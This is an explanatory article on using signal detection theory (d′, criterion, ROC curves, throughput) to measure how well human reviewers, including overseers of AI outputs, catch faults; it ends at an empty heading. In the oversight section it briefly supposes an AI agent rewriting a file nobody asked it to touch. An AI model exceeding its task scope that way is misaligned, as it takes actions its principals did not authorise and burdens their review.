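# Measuring how much a human monitor catches per hour: signal detection theory, review time and workload

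## Monitoring as a detection task

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of event apart when the evidence is imperfect. Psychologists began using it in the 1950s to study how people detect faint lights and tones. Researchers have since applied it to radiologists reading X-rays, to eyewitnesses and to people who check the output of AI systems. In monitoring, the theory can help explain why people catch more faults after an organisation gives them a new display, such as a clearer layout or a tool that highlights suspicious passages. The display may have made faults easier to see, or it may only have made people more willing to raise the alarm, and the number of catches alone does not show which.

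A reviewer works through a stream of cases. A case is a single item to review, such as an X-ray image, a server log, a security alert or a task that an AI agent has finished. Each case is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags it for action or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the case | Reviewer passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is faulty** | Hit | Miss |
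| **Case is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases flagged. These two rates determine the rest of the table, since an unflagged faulty case is a miss and an unflagged sound case is a correct rejection.

### Why catches and accuracy both mislead

If 10 of 1,000 cases are faulty, a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who flags everything catches all 10 faults but also raises 990 false alarms. A reviewer who passes every case unread is right 990 times, an accuracy of 99%. A conscientious reviewer who catches eight of the faults and wrongly flags 40 sound cases is right 958 times. That is an accuracy of 95.8%, about three points lower than passing every case unread.

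Percent correct is most obviously misleading when faults are rare, but it can also mislead when faulty and sound cases are equally common. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test with 25 faces that participants have seen before and 25 new ones. One participant says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. Another says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. Yet both sets of answers are consistent with practically the same ability to tell old faces from new. The second participant is just willing to say "old" on a weaker memory. This reading assumes that memory strength follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of face. Wixted grants this, but argues that percent correct also rests on assumptions, which its users seldom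 notice.

A test made up only of faulty cases is even worse, because anyone who flags everything gets a perfect score. Wixted calls this mistake surprisingly common in published research. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise advise organisations that rely on people to check automated work to record false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will look like a perfect detector.

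### Two heaps of evidence and a line between them

The theory's central picture, two overlapping sets of readings, is easiest to see with a gauge. *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, which O'Brien and Feldman wrote under contract to NASA, describes an experiment in which people judged from numerical readings whether a system was running normally or malfunctioning. The readings averaged 3 when the system was normal and 4 when it was malfunctioning. Both sets had a standard deviation of 1.54, so they overlapped heavily, and a reading of 3.5 was equally likely to come from either.

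An operator with a single gauge of this kind can do no better than choose a line and flag every reading above it. With the line at 3.5, the operator catches about 63% of the malfunctions and raises a false alarm on 37% of the normal readings. With the same gauge and the same eyesight, lowering the line to 3 increases catches to 74% and false alarms to half of the normal readings. Raising it to 5 reduces catches to 26% and false alarms to about 10%.

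Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones. Formally, it is the distance between the distributions of evidence for the two kinds of case, relative to their spread. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.) The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging a case. The usual measures, d′ for sensitivity and c for the criterion, are both calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

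A helpful display moves the distributions of normal and malfunction readings further apart. Participants in the NASA experiment had four gauges, and four independent readings, combined well, give twice the separation of one. With the decision threshold halfway between the distributions, an operator could then catch the same 74% of malfunctions with false alarms on 26% of normal readings, compared with 50% for a single gauge.

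Nobody in this experiment had trouble reading the numbers, which is partly why O'Brien and Feldman chose them. The uncertainty came from the overlap between the categories. Similarly, reviewers of logs or code can often read every line and still be unsure, because sound work sometimes looks odd and faulty work sometimes looks fine. Their evidence isn't numerical, but the theory still treats it as a quantity, which is how suspicious the reviewer feels. This suspicion is higher on average for faulty cases.

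Expectations and costs shift the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a signal. Someone waiting for an important call while the stereo plays will sometimes pick up a phone that has not rung. An interface can also shift the criterion unintentionally. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations said "present" on less evidence than those who worked alone, while the group with only the exploration tools used about the same criterion as those who worked alone. Measuring accuracy alone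 would have missed this shift. Each person judged just 20 sets, half of them in training, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

Wixted traces the idea that errors of judgement come from noisy evidence to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it because the nervous system adds random noise. Radar researchers, who had to tell real echoes from static, did much of the early work on modern signal detection theory. In 1954 the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. David Green and Swets wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. They objected that older methods for measuring the senses could not separate what people could perceive from what they were willing to report.

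### Effective throughput

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not account for reviewers' time, which is usually the main constraint. Effective throughput is the number of faulty cases a reviewer catches per hour of work, including time spent on false alarms. A comparison between two displays must also either hold the false-alarm rate fixed or assign a penalty to each false alarm.

Cases viewed per hour is a different measure from effective throughput and is much easier to raise. Suppose the conscientious reviewer with 1,000 cases, eight catches and 40 false alarms takes one minute to view a case and ten to follow up a flag. Viewing takes 1,000 minutes and following up the 48 flags takes 480, so the reviewer makes about one catch every three hours. A new display then halves the viewing time, but the reviewer now flags 150 sound cases while still catching eight faults. Viewing takes 500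 minutes and follow-up takes 1,580, so the reviewer makes one catch every four hours and twenty minutes. Effective throughput has fallen by more than a quarter, even though the reviewer views twice as many cases per hour of viewing.

Counting the follow-up time is not quite enough, because a false alarm also burdens other people, such as a patient who comes back for a second scan or a team whose software release has to wait. This is why the false-alarm rate needs to be either fixed or given an explicit penalty. In one of Gan and Gan's numerical illustrations, staff working without their automated checker detect 50.0% of errors when they wrongly reject 5% of sound work, and 78.9% when they wrongly reject 20%, with no change in skill. These figures are model outputs, not measurements, but a display that led real reviewers to make a similar shift would look like a large improvement to someone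 who counted only catches. The model leaves out response time, which Gan and Gan advise organisations to assess separately.

In the Benk and Miller experiment, people who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored the evidence without one were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. If sensitivity was truly equal, the recommendation saved a good deal of time. Whether it raised effective throughput depends on the consequences of the extra false alarms.

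### Human oversight of AI outputs

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, and propose using signal detection theory to study whether they do. The AI's output is the case, and an error in it is the fault. Sensitivity is how well overseers detect errors. Response bias, the paper's term for what the criterion measures, is the tendency to report an error given the perceived evidence. The paper groups the influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. It is a conceptual paper, so it offers hypotheses about what helps overseers but does not measure the size of the effects.

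After a 2025 seminar, a larger group that includes two of the same researchers built the idea into a general framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The relevant information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Late or hidden cues reduce sensitivity, and so does a cluttered screen on which people overlook them. The factors that Gaube and colleagues list as shaping interpretation include training, which could improve sensitivity, and the perceived costs of errors and interventions, which would shift the threshold for stepping in. If interpretation improves, an evaluation would still have to find out which of the two changed.

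The framework measures how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right ultimate aim, but serious harms are rare and have many causes, so hits and false alarms on known cases are much easier to count. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A target for cases viewed per hour can easily become one.

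Evidence suggests that the task is hard even for trained people. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that grew steadily worse. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings and always wrong in the last. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and those first judgements did not get significantly worse. This means that physicians were giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the AI's errors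 may not explain all of the final drop. Because the results are percentages correct, they do not show whether the physicians missed more murmurs or called more healthy hearts abnormal.

When recordings have known diagnoses, it is clear which answers are wrong, but in many real tasks people dispute what counts as a fault. Langer and colleagues face this problem when they move from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score an overseer's hits and false alarms, and reasonable people choose different standards. Code review has milder versions of this problem. If an AI agent completes its task but also rewrites a file that nobody asked it to touch, reviewers can disagree about whether the extra change is a fault or a sign of initiative.

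One way to score a monitor's flags is to stipulate what counts as a correct decision. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) did this in five studies of how people detect gender discrimination, most of them about pay rises. Participants first learned a rule that determined from an employee's scores whether the employee deserved a rise. They then reviewed a panel's decisions and flagged those that might be biased. A decision that broke the rule counted as a signal and one that followed it as noise, so every flag was either a hit or a false alarm. Participants applied a markedly different criterion when the panel had refused a rise, which harms the employee, than when it had granted one, but their sensitivity differed only a little. The fifth study traced this effect to the way participants worked out what a fair decision would have been.

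That finding complicates the simple picture of distributions and a decision threshold. A reviewer with a stricter idea of what is acceptable will flag more cases of every kind, producing the same pattern of results as a reviewer who shares the official standard but needs less evidence to flag a case. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on cases that independent judges have already settled, or on sound work with known errors planted in it. Planting errors removes disagreement about those errors, but the score then covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

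## Sensitivity: telling faulty cases from sound ones

The measure d′ combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F so that the result doesn't depend on how readily the reviewer flags cases, if two assumptions about the reviewer's evidence hold.

### Deriving d′ from two normal curves

Suppose the reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed across the sound cases, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suspicion has no natural unit, so these values only set the scale. Across the faulty cases, suspicion is normally distributed with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, d′.

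The reviewer flags a case when suspicion exceeds some threshold k. Two functions convert thresholds into rates and back. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and z reverses it: Φ(1) is about 0.84, so z(0.84) is about 1. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above k, and the hit rate is the part of the faulty curve above k:

F = Φ(−k), so z(F) = −k

H = Φ(d′ − k), so z(H) = d′ − k

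Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k:

z(H) − z(F) = d′

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of an observer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, who flags 93.32% of the faulty cases and 30.85% of the sound ones. The d′ is calculated from these rates as z(0.9332) − z(0.3085) = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the observer raises the threshold to 1.5, they flag only 69% of the faulty cases and 7% of the sound ones, but d′ is still 2.

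The two assumptions are that both curves are normal and have the same width. If either fails, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the quality of the reviewer's evidence stays the same. A single pair of rates is not enough to test the assumptions, because every pair fits some value of d′.

When the evidence is a physical reading, d′ can be calculated directly from the readings. For one of O'Brien and Feldman's gauges, the two averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1.54, so d′ is 1/1.54, or 0.65. For all four gauges combined, it is 1.30.

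### Calculating d′ from counts

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The hit rate is 80/100 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 12/100 = 0.12. NORM.S.INV in Excel, or qnorm in the statistics language R, gives z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.12) = −1.175. So d′ = 0.842 − (−1.175) = 2.02.

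The same calculation gives Wixted's two participants in the face-memory test almost the same d′, 1.99 for the one with the higher percent correct and 2.05 for the other.

A value of d′ means more when translated into hits at a stated false-alarm rate, using H = Φ(d′ + z(F)):

| d′ | Hits at 1% false alarms | Hits at 5% false alarms | Hits at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
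| 1 | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 98% |

At a d′ of 0, the reviewer flags faulty and sound cases equally often, so the flags carry no information. Even at a d′ of 3, a reviewer limited to flagging 1% of sound cases misses a quarter of the faults. The value of an extra unit depends on the starting point. At a 5% false-alarm rate, raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the hit rate, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 27.

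### Rates of 0 and 1

If the reviewer raises no false alarms, F is 0, z(0) is minus infinity and the formula gives no finite value. A hit rate of 1 causes the same problem. Short tests often produce these rates, which seldom mean that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Someone who raises no false alarms in 25 sound cases would probably raise one in the next few hundred.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total:

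corrected H = (hits + 0.5) / (faulty cases + 1)

corrected F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound cases + 1)

With 20 hits in 25 faulty cases and no false alarms in 25 sound ones, the corrected rates are 20.5/26 = 0.788 and 0.5/26 = 0.019, and d′ is 0.80 + 2.07 = 2.87. Advocates of the correction apply it to every reviewer, whether or not a rate is extreme. It changes d′ little when the rates are moderate. For example, the d′ of 2.02 from the table of counts becomes 1.99.

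Another rule, the replacement rule, changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 0.5/N and (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of cases behind the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, threshold and test length. The log-linear rule was usually more accurate and always erred on the low side, while the replacement rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 under the log-linear rule and 3.12 under the replacement rule. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, nevertheless use the replacement rule, partly because another researcher had objected that some of Hautus's settings were unrealistic. The log-linear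 rule still seems the safer default for comparing displays, since its error has a known direction.

Neither rule can supply the missing information. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the faults and raises no false alarms. After the log-linear correction, d′ still depends on the length of the test. It is 2.87 with 25 cases of each kind, 3.41 with 100 and 3.86 with 400. When many reviewers have rates of 0 or 1, Wixted recommends fixing the test, which may be too easy or too short, before applying a correction.

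### How precise an estimate of d′ is

A reviewer who took the test again with fresh cases would get slightly different counts and so a different d′. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. The usual approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967, is

SE(d′) ≈ √[ H(1 − H) / (N₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ φ(z(F))²) ]

where N₁ is the number of faulty cases, N₂ is the number of sound cases, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. For a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12, the two heights are 0.280 and 0.200, and the formula reduces to √(2.04/N₁ + 2.64/N₂). An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives approximate 95% limits:

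| Cases of each kind | Estimated d′ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 1.17 to 2.86 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 1.59 to 2.44 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 0.11 | 1.80 to 2.23 |

With 25 cases of each kind, the interval is almost too wide to be useful. At a 5% false alarm rate, its ends correspond to catching 32% and 89% of the faults. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

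Comparing two displays is harder still, because both estimates vary. If the two tests are independent and each has 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d′ has to differ by about 0.6 before the difference clearly exceeds chance. A reviewer who starts at 80% hits and 12% false alarms would have to reach about 93% hits with no extra false alarms. With 400 cases of each kind, about 87% hits would be enough.

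Adding sound cases, which are usually plentiful, reduces the standard error only up to a point. In the example, it falls from 0.43 to 0.29 with 25 faulty and 2,475 sound cases. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 25 faulty cases.

In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) computed the exact probability of every possible result for a given true d′. The usual approximate interval was quite accurate once there were about 50 to 100 cases of each kind, as long as d′ was no more than about 2.5. It is rough with fewer cases, so the first row of the table is only a guide. Suero and colleagues tested the formula as it is used in practice, with observed rates in place of the unknown true ones. With a true d′ of 3, 30 cases of each kind and a threshold away from the midpoint, it overestimated the variance (the square of the standard error) by 140% on average. Miller's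 method was never off by more than 18% in the conditions they simulated, and they provide R code for it.

Miller also found that testing two displays with different numbers of cases can make one seem better when sensitivity is the same. In 5,000 simulated experiments, every participant had a true d′ of 2.56, but half judged 20 cases of each kind and half judged 80. With the replacement rule for extreme rates, the short-test group scored significantly better on a standard statistical test in 8.8% of experiments, when chance alone should have produced that result in 2.5%. Giving both displays the same number of faulty cases and the same number of sound ones avoids the problem.

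The formula for the variance of d′ applies to one reviewer's estimate. Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, warn against applying it to a group, because that assumes everyone has the same sensitivity and threshold. Reviewers generally differ in both. A study with many reviewers should therefore calculate d′ for each person and use the observed spread of those values, which includes the differences between people and the noise in each estimate.

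### ROC curves from confidence ratings

When a reviewer only flags or passes each case, an analyst can calculate one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Also asking how sure the reviewer is takes a little extra effort but gives several pairs of rates from the same cases, because each confidence level can serve as a threshold. The analyst can count only the most confident flags, then include the next level, and so on down the scale.

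Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with invented ratings of 50 signals and 25 non-signals, here called faulty and sound cases, on a scale from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly faulty):

| Lowest rating that counts as a flag | Faulty cases flagged (of 50) | Sound cases flagged (of 25) | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 30 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
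| 4 | 38 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 46 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 50 | 17 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.86 |

The 0.02 in the top row and the 0.99 in the bottom row come from the replacement rule. Plotting the five pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, gives points on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve shows every pair of rates that a reviewer of fixed sensitivity can have as the threshold moves. A reviewer who cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones stays on the diagonal, where H equals F. The better a reviewer can tell them apart, the closer the curve bends towards the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

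The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, and it runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The ratings above allow 1,250 pairings of a faulty case with a sound one. The faulty case has the higher rating in 930 of them, and the two tie in 140. Counting each tie as half gives 1,000 out of 1,250, or 0.80. Joining the uncorrected points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath also gives exactly 0.80. This method tends to underestimate the area because straight lines pass below a bowed curve. Fitting a smooth curve based on normal distributions gives 0.82.

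Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. If one level of the scale gives a rate of 0 or 1, Hautus suggests merging it with its neighbour, so that d′ is calculated only from the reviewer's actual rates.

### Unequal spread and d_a

The d′ column in the ratings table ranges from 0.84 to 1.86, although all five rows come from the same judgements. Plotting z(H) against z(F) helps to explain why. With normal curves of equal width, z(H) = z(F) + d′, so the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1, as Swets pointed out. Now let the faulty cases have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, while the sound cases keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hit rate becomes Φ((μ − k)/σ), and the line becomes

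z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F)

The slope, usually written s, is the standard deviation of suspicion among sound cases divided by that among faulty ones. Suspicion varies more among faulty cases when the slope is below 1, as might happen if some faults were glaring and others subtle, and more among sound cases when it is above 1.

The fitted line for the ratings has a slope of 1.28 and an intercept of 1.52. The unequal spread implied by this slope cannot fully explain the scatter in d′, although Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the scatter to it. On the fitted line, d′ would fall steadily from about 1.7 to about 0.9 as the reviewer became stricter. The 1.70 in the strictest row depends on zero false alarms in 25 cases, and much of the remaining scatter could easily be chance. The slope is also uncertain with so few cases. An ordinary regression of z(H) on z(F) gives a slope of 0.99 because it ignores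 the sampling error in F, which is why Stanislaw and Todorov recommend software made for rating data.

When the spreads differ, the distance between the two means no longer has one obvious unit. The measure d_a divides it by a compromise between the two standard deviations, the square root of their average square:

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

In terms of the rates and the slope, the same quantity is

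d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The intercept of the fitted line is z(H) − s·z(F) = 1.52, so d_a = √[2/(1 + 1.28²)] × 1.52 = 1.32. If s is 1, the square root is 1 and d_a equals d′. The area under the fitted curve is Φ(d_a/√2), which gives the 0.82 above. With equal spread, d′ values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to areas of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98.

Neither d_a nor the area fully determines how many faults a reviewer catches at a given false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the fitted line implies a hit rate of 28%. A reviewer with the same d_a and area but a slope of 1 would catch 37%. An organisation that can tolerate only a few false alarms should therefore read the hit rate off the curve at the false-alarm rate it can accept, and report both that hit rate and the area.

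### What each measure assumes

Analysts often have only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which they can summarise with any of several measures. A′ ("A-prime") is a popular estimate of the area under the ROC curve that needs no z-transformation and no correction for rates of 0 or 1.

| Measure | Calculation | What it assumes about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | z(H) − z(F) | Normal curves of equal spread |
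| d_a | √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)] | Normal curves of any spread; ratings or several thresholds must supply s |
| Area, points joined by lines | Pairs of rates from ratings | No particular shape, though it runs low with few points |
| Area, fitted curve | Φ(d_a/√2) | Normal curves of any spread |
| Area from one pair of rates | Φ(d′/√2) | Normal curves of equal spread |
| A′, when H ≥ F | ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)] | Equal spread, with a shape that changes as sensitivity rises |
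| Percent correct, equal numbers of each kind | (H + 1 − F)/2 | A straight ROC line, along which H and F rise by equal amounts |

The last assumption has an odd consequence. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms is 84% correct. If percent correct measured pure sensitivity, this reviewer could become stricter and catch 68% of the faults with no false alarms, which is also 84% correct. On the normal model, a reviewer who cut false alarms to one in a thousand would catch only about 14% of the faults.

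Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) argue that A′ makes assumptions about the shape of the evidence distributions, although many researchers chose it because they believed it made none. They measured how far A′, d′ and the area calculated from d′ differ from their true values. For people of known sensitivity, they computed every result a test could produce and averaged the estimates. They covered tests with 8 to 512 cases of each kind, hit and false-alarm rates from 0.01 to 0.99, and several ratios between the spreads of the two distributions. They applied the log-linear correction to d′ and its area.

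With equal spread, d′ and the area calculated from it were too low on average. The error could be large with 16 cases of each kind, especially when the false-alarm rate was 1% or the hit rate was 99%, but was minimal with 256. A′ erred in both directions, and adding cases did not remove the error, because A′ converges on a value from a different model of the evidence. An earlier comparison based on percentage errors had favoured A′. Verde and colleagues object that a percentage error in a distance, such as d′, means something different from one in an area. When they compared A′ with the area calculated from d′, A′ lost its advantage, and they found little statistical reason to use it.

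Unequal spread caused more persistent errors in all three measures. With a slope below 1, d′ came out too high for strict reviewers, who have few hits and few false alarms, and too low for lenient ones. A slope above 1 reversed the pattern. A change of threshold alone can therefore look like a change in sensitivity. The error could exceed 20% when the hit and false-alarm rates were both very high or both very low, and adding cases barely reduced it.

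Verde and colleagues advise collecting ratings where possible. If only one pair of rates is available, they suggest encouraging reviewers to make misses and false alarms equally often, because the errors in estimated sensitivity are then smaller. This suits a laboratory better than a monitoring desk, where reviewers see many cases, most of them sound, and have good reason to be strict because false alarms are burdensome.

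## The criterion: how readily a reviewer raises an alarm

Two measures, c and β, describe how much suspicion a reviewer requires before flagging a case.

### Measuring the criterion with c and β

The threshold k in the derivation of d′ counts upwards from the average suspicion of sound cases. The curves for faulty and sound cases cross halfway between their means, at d′/2. The criterion c is the distance from that crossing point to the threshold:

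c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer flags sparingly when c is positive and on slight evidence when c is negative. A reviewer with 80% hits and 12% false alarms has a c of −½(0.842 − 1.175) = 0.17, which is slightly strict. In Wixted's face-memory test, the participant who said "old" to half of the new faces has a c of −1.03, and the other participant has a c of 0.

β (beta) expresses the same threshold as a likelihood ratio, the height of the faulty curve at k divided by the height of the sound curve. With a β of 3, the reviewer flags a case only if its level of suspicion is at least three times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. For normal curves of equal spread,

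β = φ(k − d′)/φ(k) = exp(k·d′ − d′²/2)

ln β = d′(k − d′/2) = c × d′

Stanislaw and Todorov calculate β for their example observer, who has a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the signal distribution has a height of 0.1295 and the noise distribution has a height of 0.3521, so β is 0.1295 / 0.3521, or 0.37. ln β is therefore −1.00, which equals c (−0.5) times d′ (2).

A neutral reviewer has a c of 0 and a β of 1. Away from neutral, β can change with sensitivity even when c stays the same. If c stays at 0.75 while d′ rises from 1.5 to 2.5, β rises from 3.1 to 6.5. This is one reason many researchers now prefer c for describing how readily someone flags. Another is that c only requires reviewers to compare their suspicion with a cut-off, which some researchers find more plausible than people working with likelihood ratios. β is more convenient for judging whether a criterion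 is good, because the best β depends only on prevalence and how bad each kind of error is.

Published values of c are not always directly comparable, because definitions differ. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so a positive value means a readiness to flag. Wixted prints the formula without the minus sign but gives the lenient participant's c as −1, which is correct only with the sign included. Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* (in press), uses c for the threshold called k here, so d′/2 must be subtracted from Landy's values to get c as defined here.

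### The criterion with the lowest expected cost

Let p be the prevalence of faults, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per case is

p × C_M × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × C_FA × F

Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more faults and flags a few more sound cases. The height of each curve at the threshold determines how many of each. Lowering it further is worthwhile until the saving on misses equals the added cost of false alarms:

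p × C_M × φ(k − d′) = (1 − p) × C_FA × φ(k)

Rearranging gives the best criterion in both forms:

best β = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA/C_M]

best c = ln(best β)/d′

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The original version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, adding them to the harm from the corresponding errors. If a third of cases are faulty and the stakes are equal, the best β is 2. If faulty and sound cases are equally common but being right about a faulty one matters twice as much, the best β is ½.

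Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so prevalence and the consequences of errors each shift the criterion by an amount that does not depend on the other. Landy points out that for airport baggage screeners and radiologists, the two shifts are in opposite directions. Bombs and tumours are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one can be disastrous, which favours a lenient criterion.

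Stated as a probability, the rule is that the reviewer should flag any case whose chance of being faulty exceeds C_FA/(C_FA + C_M). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The reviewer should therefore flag many cases that are very probably sound.

The hard part is usually estimating how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. Swets and colleagues note that the formula needs only the ratio between the two. An organisation that can't estimate even the ratio can instead decide what false-alarm rate it will tolerate and catch as many faults as possible within that limit. Every criterion implies some ratio, even if nobody has estimated it. For example, aiming for the highest percentage of correct decisions treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

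### A thousand cases, ten of them faulty

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 faces 1,000 cases, 10 of them faulty, and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The best β is 99/50 = 1.98, so the best c is ln(1.98)/1.5, or about 0.46. Costs in the table are in units of one false alarm and exclude the reviewer's time.

| c | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
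| 0.75 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 66 | 316 |
| 0.46 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 113 | 305 |
| 0 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 224 | 338 |

Moving the criterion from 0.75 to 0.46 adds about 40 false alarms for each extra fault caught, which is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. Moving it from 0.46 to 0 adds about 71 for each extra fault caught, which exceeds that limit. A moderate shift therefore reduces the total harm from errors, while a large shift increases it.

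If the reviewer's criterion is 0.75 with an old display and 0.46 with a new one, while d′ stays at 1.5, the organisation is about 3% better off with the new display. But it could have had the same improvement without buying a display, by asking the reviewer to flag a little more readily. If the new display instead moves the criterion to 0, catches rise by more than half, but the organisation is worse off than with the old display.

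A gain in sensitivity helps much more in this example. With a d′ of 2 and the best criterion for it, about 0.34, the reviewer catches 7.4 faults with 89 false alarms, at a total cost of about 217. The reviewer catches slightly fewer faults than the lenient reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, but at less than two-thirds of the cost. The best c also moved from 0.46 to 0.34, although prevalence and costs stayed the same. A better display should therefore change a reviewer's c even if their priorities stay the same, so a change in c doesn't prove that priorities have changed.

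The verdict on any shift depends heavily on the cost ratio. With the same reviewer and the same 1,000 cases, the best criterion runs from almost never flagging to flagging most of what arrives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 0.1 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 6.2 | 113 |
| 99 | 0 | 7.7 | 224 |
| 500 | −1.08 | 9.7 | 623 |

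The first row describes a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible and catches one fault in a hundred. The table can also be read in reverse, to infer how a reviewer weighs misses against false alarms. A reviewer with a c of 0.75 has a β of 3.1 and behaves as if a miss were 99/3.1, or about 32, times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who think a miss is worse than that have a reason to ask for more flags, whatever display they use.

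Swets and colleagues give a similar example from mammography. A radiologist who recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and recall 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, the same radiologist might find 95 and recall 50. The two cut-offs give nearly the same d′, 1.68 and 1.64, so the radiologist is reading the images about equally well. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, the lower cut-off finds 1.5 more cancers and recalls 297 more healthy women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a late diagnosis and of a needless recall, which measures of the radiologist's skill don't capture.

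### What moves a criterion

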